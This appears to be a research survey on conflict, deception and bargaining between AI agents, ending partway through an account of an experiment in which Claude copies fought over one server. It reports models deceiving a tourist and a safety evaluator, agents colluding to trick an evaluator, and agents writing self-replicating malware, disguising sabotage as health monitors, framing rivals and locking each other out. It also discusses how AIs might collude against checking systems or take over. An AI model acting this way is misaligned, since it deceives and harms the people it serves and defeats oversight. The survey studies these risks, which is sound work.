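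*Quote Stuffing*, a study in *Financial Management*, looked for sudden bursts of quoting on US exchanges. More than 74% of listed securities had at least one in 2010. During the bursts, orders became smaller and shorter-lived, trading costs and short-term volatility rose, and it became harder to trade without moving the price. The study counted bursts but had no way to identify the motives behind them, so it is unclear how much of the activity was sabotage. Whatever triggered a burst may also have caused some of the extra cost and volatility.

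AI agents can also flood a system without aiming to keep information from one another. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that each requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or roughly one for every 20,500 requests. A single program sending 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours to send 2.4 million.

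Each agent responded sensibly to a crowded queue by asking more often. But the agents ran on similar models in similar circumstances, so they all did this, and the queue became nearly useless. An observer who saw only the traffic could easily mistake it for an attack, and the victim of a flood can't tell from the traffic alone whether to retaliate or suggest taking turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates.

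### Distorting what a rival learns

Companies and AI systems often run small trials to find out whether something is worth doing on a large scale. A competitor can spoil a trial by changing its result, without tampering with any data feed.

*A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models a new firm that doesn't know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. The established firm undercuts it to make that profit harder to interpret. The low price isn't meant to signal the established firm's costs or toughness, because everyone in the model already knows its characteristics.

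This can go on even when it fools nobody, as an invented example shows. B tries out a new delivery district for a month and will stay if the district is profitable. A can offer customers secret discounts that reduce B's profit by 3. Suppose the district would earn B 2 without the discounts. If B doesn't know about them, it sees a loss of 1 and leaves. If B expects them, it adds 3 to the result it sees, correctly estimates the profit at 2, and stays.

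A still can't safely stop discounting. Suppose the district would really bring B −1, so B ought to leave. With the discounts, B sees −4, adds back the 3 it expects to lose to sabotage, and correctly leaves. Without them, B sees −1, still adds 3, and stays in a district that loses money. As long as B expects sabotage, A has to continue it to keep B from overestimating the district. A pays for the discounts and B loses income during the trial, but B makes the same final decision it would have made if both had known there was no interference.

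Interference of this kind doesn't always keep competitors out. Rasmusen (1997) studied a later model in which a potential rival observes an established firm's profits, which the firm can manipulate. He found that the possibility of manipulation can either encourage or discourage entry into markets that nobody yet serves.

*Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* uses the coffee market in the eastern United States as its example of a disrupted test market. When Procter & Gamble began selling Folgers in eastern cities in the 1970s, General Foods, which made Maxwell House, responded with heavy discounts there. Sales during a price war are poor evidence of what a firm would sell in normal times, so they are little help in deciding whether to expand further.

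The same work describes in more detail how a price war can distort what other firms learn from watching a market. Sixteen years after the Bell telephone company came to Madison, Wisconsin, a local company entered at half of Bell's price. Within three months Bell had cut its rates to a quarter of their original level, and it kept them low for 13 years. The local company attracted about 7,000 customers in the wider area, compared with Bell's 1,150, but it paid a dividend of only about 1% a year and couldn't raise the money for a long-distance network. It eventually sold out to Bell for less than its shareholders had invested. Organisers of a rival network in Milwaukee then failed to find capital.

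A firm considering another city could read this history as a warning about Bell or as a sign that telephone service paid badly. *Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* points out that either reading would deter it. The case does not isolate the effect of pricing, since Bell also refused to connect the newcomer to its network and pressed banks not to finance independent companies. But it shows that a result can mislead systems that were not the target, which may matter for AI agents that learn from shared records of what others have tried.

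### Falsifying

If B's feed names the blocked road on a share r of mornings, the payoffs are those of an unreliable feed that is right with probability 1 − r. As long as r is at most 1/2, B still does best to follow the feed, so

A expects 6 + 4r

B expects 6(1 − r)

When r is 1/2, B does no better than it would without the feed. If the feed is wrong more often than that, and B knows it, B does better by taking the road the feed doesn't indicate. A feed that B knows is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right.

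| Share of mornings on which the feed is wrong | If B trusts the feed | If B knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| 1/4 | A 7, B 4.5 | A 7, B 4.5 |
| 1/2 | A 8, B 3 | A 8, B 3 |
| 3/4 | A 9, B 1.5 | A 7, B 4.5 |
| 1 | A 10, B 0 | A 6, B 6 |

Falsifying the feed therefore works better for A than blocking it only while B misjudges how often the feed is wrong. If B's estimate is accurate, the most A can do by falsifying reports is make them useless, which leaves B no worse off than if A had blocked the feed.

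The advantage may not last long. Suppose A makes the feed wrong every morning, and B works this out after the first. If B then does the opposite of what the feed reports, A earns 10 on the first morning and 6 on each later one. After two mornings A has 16, the same as from cutting the feed, and from the third morning on it is behind. A can avoid this by switching to random reports as soon as B becomes suspicious, because a feed that is right half the time is useless to B. Control over a feed is therefore worth at least as much to A as the power to cut it, before counting effort and risk. Both are likely to be greater for falsifying, though, because A has to change the reports without leaving traces and has to know the truth to make them wrong every time.

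#### Telling which source is false

B can catch a false source sooner if it has others to compare it with. Anthropic tested how well models do this by giving a listening agent partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, and one scout gave false reports relevant to those decisions at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

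Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averages all the reports and one that drops an informant once it contradicts two others. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that knows which informant is lying, and the ordering was the same in all four scenarios.

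The scripted liar was probably easier to catch than a rival would be. It lied at a fixed rate and didn't adapt, and because the reports overlapped, its lies were bound to contradict someone eventually. A rival that could choose when to lie would tell the truth wherever another informant could check it and lie only about the rest. The test also penalized only excessive trust. A listener that learned to discount any report the others don't confirm would do well against the liar but badly in Anthropic's test with divided facts, where the unconfirmed report was the one that mattered.

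#### Language models that mislead each other

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, put four models in the liar's position. In one game, a restaurant consultant advises a tourist who wants authentic food. The consultant knows which of two restaurants is authentic and earns a 20% commission from the other. The two payoffs are

consultant: −(a − θ − b)²

tourist: −(a − θ)²

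where θ is the truth, a is the tourist's action, and b is the consultant's bias. The tourist does best when a equals θ, while the consultant wants a to be off by b.

Without being told to deceive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet misled the tourist in as many as 85% of trials when the tourist trusted it completely and both could see their past consultations. Three of the four models misled the tourist in most trials under those conditions. When the tourist trusted the consultant only partly, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did so in at most half of the trials, but their lies worked 95% to 100% of the time.

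The success rates are less impressive than they look, because in some conditions the game fixes the tourist's trust at its maximum, and because the tourists were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were already old models in 2025. In a second game, a model under safety evaluation could confess to being misaligned or deceive the evaluator, another AI model. All four models deceived it every time. But their instructions said that insecure code had infected them and that they no longer shared human values, so the result may mostly reflect role-playing.

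In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents more ways to compete. Each agent managed industry and weapons, drew on a shared natural environment, and could attack a neighbour to take its industry. In some versions, agents announced their next attack, and the researchers compared the announcements with what the agents did. Agents made false announcements even without permission to lie. Explicit permission made lying more frequent, mainly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayal.

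The announcements still lowered the risk that every player would lose, although they didn't reduce the fighting. Agents that could see their neighbours' status attacked more, but they also preserved more of the environment and more of them survived together. The experimenters also gave the agents false information, telling them that green energy would regenerate the environment when it only slowed the damage. Giving agents the true state of the environment reduced both the damage and the lying, so a single reliable source of information seems to have improved behaviour even among agents that could not rely on each other.

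An agent can also falsify information for reasons other than influencing where a rival goes or what it buys. One coding agent in Anthropic's server conflict planned to have its program answer status checks under a rival's name. An agent in a moderated system might falsely accuse a rival to get the moderator to act against it.

### Systems that learn from feedback

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Its answers can still affect the world. If people believe a forecast that a company will do well, they may buy from it and invest in it, which helps make the forecast true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to give answers that will come true because people read them.

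Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from episodes in which nobody reads the answer. Most of the time, the oracle answers, shuts down without any reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

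R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity being estimated, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². The oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, so its best strategy is to report what it expects F to be if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a graph in which the actual world has no path to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

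Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on those people read, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

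*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to the design for this reason. Whoever asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. The alternative is to look for an answer p that stays correct after people have read it:

P(event | what is known, answer = p) = p

In the company example, the corresponding prediction is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But there can be more than one such prediction. Either a forecast that a bank will fail or a forecast that it will survive can come true because depositors believe it, so an oracle that picks one decides whether the bank fails. The choice is between an answer that doesn't influence events but may be wrong, and one that is right partly because it influenced them.

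Both approaches assume the oracle's training signal is sound. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an online post, warns that an oracle might expect a hostile agent to take over that signal, and might then give answers that help the agent and harm the oracle's user.

Counterfactual oracles can also spoil each other's training even when none is hostile. Suppose two firms each run one and ask about the same company. On a day when the machine hides the first oracle's answer, people may still read the second's and act on it. The first oracle then learns from an outcome that the second has influenced, and on other days the reverse happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the machine has hidden the first one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that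 if people routinely turn to another oracle when the first shows a blank screen, the first one's answers become harder to interpret.

The company example shows how far this can go. Suppose each machine hides its own oracle's answer on 1% of days, independently of the other, and people react to a single published prediction as before. When the machine hides the first oracle's answer, there is a 99% chance that people read the second's. If the two oracles settle on the same prediction o, it has to satisfy

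o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6o)

which gives about 10.4. Each firm followed the recipe for avoiding self-fulfilling predictions, and together they have come almost all the way back to 10.5.

The solution is for both machines to hide their answers on the same days, so that the oracles learn the true figure of 6. A commenter on the same post pointed out that this requires the owners to share one source of random numbers and use it in the same way. Cooperating firms could easily arrange this, but competing firms might not, because on any day when one firm hides its machine's answer, the other gains by showing its own.

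## Retaliation, first strikes and bargains between rival systems

Once B can also attack A, the two delivery systems face the same problem as the firms with oracles, because each gains by breaking an arrangement that benefits both.

### When both systems can attack

Suppose each system can cut off the other's feed for the day, and neither learns of the other's decision in time to react. If both attack, both have to guess, and each earns 4 on average, the same as when a shared feed breaks.

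| | B leaves A's feed alone | B cuts off A's feed |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B's feed alone | A 6, B 6 | A 3, B 8 |
| A cuts off B's feed | A 8, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A gets more by attacking whether B attacks (4 instead of 3) or not (8 instead of 6). The same is true for B, so in this Prisoner's Dilemma both attack and get 4, though each would have got 6 if neither had attacked.

If c is the effort and risk of an attack, the attacker gains 2 − c against a peaceful rival and 1 − c against a rival that is also attacking. The gain is smaller when both attack because a blind system has only a 50% chance of finding the road its rival has left free.

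| Cost of an attack | What happens in equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | both attack | 4 − c each |
| Between 1 and 2 | exactly one attacks | 8 − c for the attacker, 3 for the victim |
| Above 2 | neither attacks | 6 each |

In the middle range, each system would rather be the attacker, and the game does not determine which one will be. Both systems may also choose at random, each attacking with probability 2 − c. If c is 1.5, each attacks on half of the mornings and earns 4.5 on average.

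If each system cares only about its lead, an attack is still worth 5 when the rival attacks too. Both therefore attack whenever the attacker loses less than 5 by attacking, and neither ends up ahead.

### Retaliation over many mornings

Delivery systems meet every morning, so each can punish the other later. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy called grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the other defects once and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor from one morning to the next, which can also stand for the chance that there will be another morning. If attacks cost nothing, A compares

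restraint: 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ)

attack: 8 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 8 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good if δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 1/2, so two systems that expect at least an even chance of meeting again can keep the peace without an outside authority.

The systems may also fail to hold back, because attacking every morning is still an equilibrium however patient they are. If both know which morning is the last, neither has a reason to hold back that day, and the same reasoning then applies to the day before. The trading agents that Galanis tested didn't seem to work backwards like this, so a known end date may weaken restraint less in practice than in theory.

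Cooperation that rests on the threat of retaliation can also be brittle. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours and punish the defector. As conditions gradually changed, the number of players who could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all of them to none.

### Retaliation depends on information

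Grim trigger works only if B knows when A has attacked, and an attack on B's feed can take away that knowledge. Suppose B recognises each attack with probability m. An attack earns A an extra 2 today and, with probability m, costs it 2 on every later morning. Restraint is then worthwhile only if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + m)

If B recognises every attack, the threshold is again 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if B recognises half of them, and to 0.91 if B recognises one in ten. An attacker that can freeze a feed unnoticed is much less likely to face retaliation than one that has to shut it off.

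The opposite mistake, treating an accidental feed outage as an attack, is just as damaging. Suppose this happens on 5% of mornings. The chance of 20 mornings without a false alarm is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Under grim trigger, the peace will therefore probably end within a month even if neither system attacks first.

Patience makes this worse, because a patient system gives more weight to the long conflict that follows the false alarm. The systems lose much less if the punishment is shorter. One morning of retaliation isn't enough to deter an attack, since the attacker gains 2 today and loses only 2 tomorrow, but two mornings will deter a fairly patient system. The table shows each system's average payoff per morning, weighted by the discount factor, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each peaceful morning. It leaves out the harm from the outages.

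| Discount factor | Permanent retaliation | Two mornings of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.38 | 5.84 |
| 0.99 | 4.34 | 5.82 |

These figures assume that both systems know when a punishment starts and ends, which they may not after an accidental outage. If B's feed fails and B retaliates, A sees an attack it did nothing to provoke. Under tit for tat, where each system copies what the other did the day before, a single false alarm leads B to attack on Tuesday, A on Wednesday, B on Thursday and so on. Each then averages 5.5, and another false alarm at the wrong moment leaves both attacking every day.

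B could tell A that it retaliated only because its feed was down. But A can't easily check this, and once B accepts outages as an excuse, A can use the same excuse for a real attack. Leniency keeps accidents from ending the peace, but it also helps an attacker pass off an attack as an accident, so the best length of punishment depends on how well each side can tell accidents from attacks.

### Striking first

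Retaliation also fails as a threat if the first strike removes the ability to retaliate. Suppose A's attack has a probability s of locking B out for good, so that A earns 8 every morning from then on. Otherwise B retaliates forever. A holds back only if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − s))

At s = 1/4 the threshold is 2/3. Once s reaches 1/2, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the extreme example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate in later rounds.

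Fearon also works out how a first-strike advantage affects bargaining. Two sides dispute something worth 1. A wins a fight with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second, and fighting costs the sides c_A and c_B. A split that gives A the share x holds without enforcement only if neither side gains by a surprise attack:

p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B

Suppose two agents divide a pool of computing time in this way, and each loses 0.15 by fighting. If A wins 60% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If the figures are 70% and 30%, each agent expects 0.55 from striking first, so no split holds. Both would still prefer an enforced equal split to a fight with even odds, which is worth only 0.35 to each.

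Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often remove every peaceful bargain between states. The European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable bargains, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war. Software may be closer than armies to his example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to kill the other by stealth, since an agent with administrator rights might shut out a rival with one command.

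He also doubts that mutual fear alone would start a war. If neither side wants to attack unless the other does, as in the Stag Hunt between two agents on a server, he expects a few rational parties to settle the matter by talking. That seems right as long as they can talk. If an outage or an attack has closed the channel between them, each has to guess the other's intentions from its silence.

### Why rational rivals still fight

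Fighting usually destroys something, so some agreement would leave both sides better off than a fight. Two delivery systems that attack each other every morning earn 8 between them instead of 12. If they stopped, they could divide the extra 4 in many ways. Fearon's two main explanations for why rational parties fail to reach such an agreement before fighting are private information and the inability to make binding commitments. He considers a third, stakes that can't be divided, logically possible but less convincing.

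#### Private information

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew the quality of its own army better than Russia did. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't simply tell Russia, because Russia had no reason to believe it and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made victory less likely.

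An AI system with a secret way into a rival's feed is in the same position. Suppose A offers to leave B's feed alone if B stays off the clear road twice a week. B can't tell whether A is bluffing. A could prove it has access by describing the weakness, but B would then repair it, leaving A with nothing to bargain with. Of the proofs A can keep some control over, an actual attack is the most convincing.

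In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests an option that states don't have. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Two systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the bargain requires. The copies might report that system A would win a conflict 70% of the time without saying how. This assumes that both sides can trust the inspection and keep the copies from leaking anything else. Clifton adds that a very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.

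Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information is a poor explanation for long conflicts, because after a few years of fighting both sides know fairly well what the other can do. Two software agents could learn each other's capabilities in an afternoon. If they are still attacking each other after thousands of exchanges, the cause is probably something other than uncertainty about strength.

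#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's account of preventive war applies to a system whose rival is about to be upgraded. Suppose A and B share something worth 1 in each period, and each values the next period at 0.9 times the current one. A has a 30% chance of winning a fight now and an 80% chance after its upgrade. The winner keeps everything from then on, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 1.

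After the upgrade, A can demand nine-tenths of the total every period, because B would do no better by fighting. The best A can offer today is the whole amount for one period and a tenth in every later period, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. A would be willing to promise never to use its new strength, but B attacks because nothing would make A keep that promise. If the upgrade raised A's chances of winning only from 30% to 33%, B could expect 6.13 from peace and would accept it.

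Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power is the mechanism common to preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that make whoever holds them stronger. AI systems may be especially prone to such shifts, since their owners can replace a model with a much more capable one overnight.

#### Stakes that can't be divided

The online shop can run only one back end, so the Go agent and the Rust agent can't divide the stakes. They could toss a coin, which would give each an even chance and save them both the fight. Clifton points out that the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something forces it to. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes aren't a separate cause of war, because there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, but neither can commit to it. The retailer can enforce the toss on its own server, but two agents from different companies may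 have nobody to do that.

#### Commitments and motives that cause conflict

Being able to make binding commitments can cause fights as well as prevent them. Suppose each attack in the routing game takes 1.5 from the attacker's earnings, so a system that is sure to be attacked earns more by not attacking. Each system then has a reason to commit to attacking, hoping the other will give way. If both commit at the same time, each earns 2.5, less than the 3 a system earns when only the other attacks. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and warns that making AI systems somewhat better at keeping their word could also lead them to carry out more threats.

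The bargaining argument also assumes that both sides dislike the losses from fighting. Clifton argues that training that selects agents for beating others can produce something like spite, which offsets those losses. Fearon leaves out wars in which leaders enjoy the gains and let their citizens bear the losses, although he thinks such wars matter a great deal. An AI agent can resemble such a leader if its instructions mention only its task and its owner pays for the repairs. Making each agent faithful to its owner would fix that, but Hammond and colleagues stress that the owners' interests can still clash.

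### Agreements written in code

Software agents can bind themselves in ways that people can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld summarise work by Deng and Conitzer on disarmament in steps, where players take turns giving up options and each continues only after checking that the other has done its part. The delivery systems could do this with access rights, perhaps starting with the rights to each other's spare feeds. The steps must be planned so that neither system gains by stopping halfway. Some games allow no such plan, and finding out whether one exists is computationally hard in general. The method also assumes that each side can verify that the other has given up an option and can't secretly get it back.

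Each owner can also submit a program that reads the rival's program before acting. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner gains by submitting a different one. In the simplest version, each program leaves the other's feed alone if the two programs are identical and attacks otherwise. An owner who submits anything else earns at most 4 instead of 6. Since the check comes before anyone acts, the agreement works even in a game played only once, where a first strike would leave nobody to retaliate.

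The drawback is that the two programs must match exactly, and programs from different companies almost never do. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program by Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates unconditionally, and each program back up the chain then copies that cooperation. A program that always attacks gets 8 from this opponent 1% of the time and 4 the rest of the time, for an average of 4.04, which is less than a cooperator gets.

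Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will. Two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other's proof first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) put this theory into a form a computer can check and settled a question earlier work had left open.

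#### Reading a rival's program in practice

Programs are hard to analyse in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's source code. Analysing the code worked so poorly that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

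Language models may be better at reading other agents' programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability by showing models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a random string. Newer models probably do better, but a model that misjudges about one program in eight is much less reliable than a proof.

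Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all running Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and revise their own. Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents the most, and only they used feints, but they didn't substantially outscore them.

All of these schemes assume that the program on display is the one that will run. Most of what a language-model agent does depends on billions of numbers in a neural network, which a rival can't read as code and which the owner may not want to publish. Duclaux and colleagues therefore model partial transparency, where each program has only a belief about which program it faces, and test it on the Prisoner's Dilemma. With greater transparency, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more of it emerged in simulated evolution. They present this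 as a warning, because cooperation between an AI and the one assigned to check it is collusion.

### Agreements that make conflict less costly

Some agreements leave open who would win and only make the bad outcomes less bad. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of the game of Chicken:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
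|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will accept a coin toss. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, but it would never do so on its own because swerving is always better for it. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting, and to carry out a milder result that depends on what they wrote. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so if both write "dare", each loses 2 instead of 9. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

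The new game has the same shape as the old one and no outcome is worse for anyone, so each player can prefer it without changing its beliefs about who would win. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off however the players would have played. It requires binding joint commitments and, in this version, payments between the players. It also assumes that players treat two games of the same shape the same way.

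The routing game has the same structure as Chicken if attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by between 1 and 2, but payments can't improve it in this way. Peace already gives the largest possible total, so the new game has to leave the peaceful payoff at 6. If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 1.5, any rescaling that keeps 6 fixed but changes the other payoffs will lower either the attacker's 6.5 or the victim's 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around such limits by letting the players sell an outsider a contract that depends on the game's outcome. This works in nearly every game that isn't constant-sum, but the players need a willing buyer.

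Their approach allows that the players may not share a view of how the game would go. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines how players who do assign probabilities to the outcomes could use programs that read each other's code to limit the losses when bargaining fails.

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

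In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to substitute threats as they would to ordinary ones, using 101 scenarios. Explaining the idea in the instructions worked poorly. Training the model on pairs of threats worked better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a threat is a substitute, translates it into an ordinary threat, and then answers the translation in a fresh context. These two methods worked about equally well, but the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

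Surrogate goals protect an agent only if the threatener believes the agent has them. They also don't help against attacks that benefit the attacker directly, as cutting off B's feed benefits A.

### Would advanced AIs fight or make deals?

People who study the risks of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, disagree about what several such systems with different goals would do to each other. Some proposals for keeping people safe depend on the answer, because they use AI systems to check other AI systems.

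Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion a losing strategy. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, see what the others do and deal with one another repeatedly. Designers can instead use many different systems, few channels between them, one-off tasks and rival critics that each get credit for finding faults. Drexler thinks good engineering favours these choices anyway. He claims only that people can build arrangements in which collusion fails, not that AIs would never collude.

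The number of systems matters if any one of them can expose the plot. If each of 20 critics independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is about a 12% chance that all of them stay silent. If the 20 are copies that always decide alike, that chance rises to 90%. Drexler's argument therefore depends heavily on the systems differing in ways that affect this decision.

Critics doubt that people could maintain such differences. They argue that if 20 systems much smarter than their overseers would all gain by cooperating, it is arrogant to assume they won't find a way. Very good reasoners may come to think alike and so predict each other without communicating. They may also verify each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or agree to build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. People couldn't easily join such a deal, since they can't prove what they will do and negotiate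 far more slowly. On this view, setting mutually misaligned AIs against each other fails because each finds it easier to reach a deal with the other AIs than with people.

The critics compare this to rival colonial powers that exploited the same people. Their opponents reply that those powers also fought each other constantly, and that peoples who chose the right ally sometimes did much better. Another reply is that an AI system that handles short requests one at a time and forgets each one has little opportunity to plot. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that support the critics, at least on capability. In incidents involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. But those agents shared a goal, so the incidents are weaker evidence about rivals.

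In the "battle royale" scenario, AI systems end up in open conflict. If each system wants to remake the world in its own way, every new system is a mortal threat to the others. Waiting makes a system stronger but also gives it more rivals. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of taking over today, its chance doubles each year, and the number of rivals grows by half each year. If all of them are equally likely to win the final contest, waiting seven years raises its overall chance to about 6%. If the growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls every year, and the system's best option is to attack at once, with a 1% chance of success. Such a world would have many failed attacks, which would at least warn people.

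This scenario treats the contest as more zero-sum than it is. Two systems with unrelated goals would each rather have an even chance of getting everything than see both switched off, so they have a common interest in dealing with whoever might switch them off. They could also divide the resources in proportion to their strength, as Fearon's argument would suggest. Supporters of the scenario answer that nobody could enforce the division once one side pulled ahead. The disagreement is therefore largely about the commitment problem, that is, about how well advanced AIs could bind themselves and check on each other.

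Clifton expects the ability to inspect other systems or design trustworthy successors to arrive unevenly. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either, and a system that takes time to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals. Fighting may therefore be most likely early on, with deals becoming more likely later.

Either outcome could be bad for people. *The Polarity Problem* compares humanity to a small state that can gain influence among great powers by joining a coalition. Even if most of the AI systems were misaligned, people might have some say as partners of the others. But if the AI systems fought a long and pointless war, people could be civilian casualties, even if many of the systems were on their side.

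## Experiments on escalation and truces between AI agents

The debate about whether advanced AIs would fight or make deals mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet. But today's agents can already sabotage one another, and a few experiments have recorded how their fights begin and end.

Programs with clashing instructions interfered with each other long before language models. Wikipedia lets volunteers run bots, small programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues studied the encyclopedia's first ten years and found bots that undid each other's edits, sometimes for years. Geiger and Halfaker reexamined the records and concluded that most of these reversals were ordinary maintenance. The bots couldn't work out that they had an opponent and could only undo another edit, whereas the agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment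 could investigate and had administrator rights.

### Three agents and one server

In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a back end written in Python. Each copy was instructed to migrate the back end to a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched the copies for four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes for each model.

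In these experiments, an agent finishes its work, checks the server later and finds a different program running in place of its own. A crash, a backup system or a colleague with different instructions could explain this, but all the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They were wrong about the motive, since each rival was only following an instruction much like their own. It was still reasonable to expect the obstruction to continue, because an agent told to install a Go back end will probably replace the Rust one again.

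The agents then began sabotaging one another. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' programs, disabled rivals' user accounts, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. The agents also hid what they were doing. One copy of Opus 4.8 planned to disguise its script as a routine health monitor so that the others wouldn't find and stop it.

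With three agents, a disguise can also shift the blame. If the Go agent's sabotage looks like the Rust agent's work, the TypeScript agent will retaliate against the Rust agent, which then has its own reason to fight. Two-player models of retaliation leave this out, because a victim with only one rival knows whom to suspect.

The most decisive move was a lockout, in which one agent removed the others' administrator rights, locked their accounts or blocked their remote connections. Agents that are locked out can no longer see what is running on the server or read messages left there, so a winner that wants to offer terms has to restore their access or find another channel. One copy of Mythos Preview considered a lockout and called it "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless war that would make the server unusable.

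### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by their endings:

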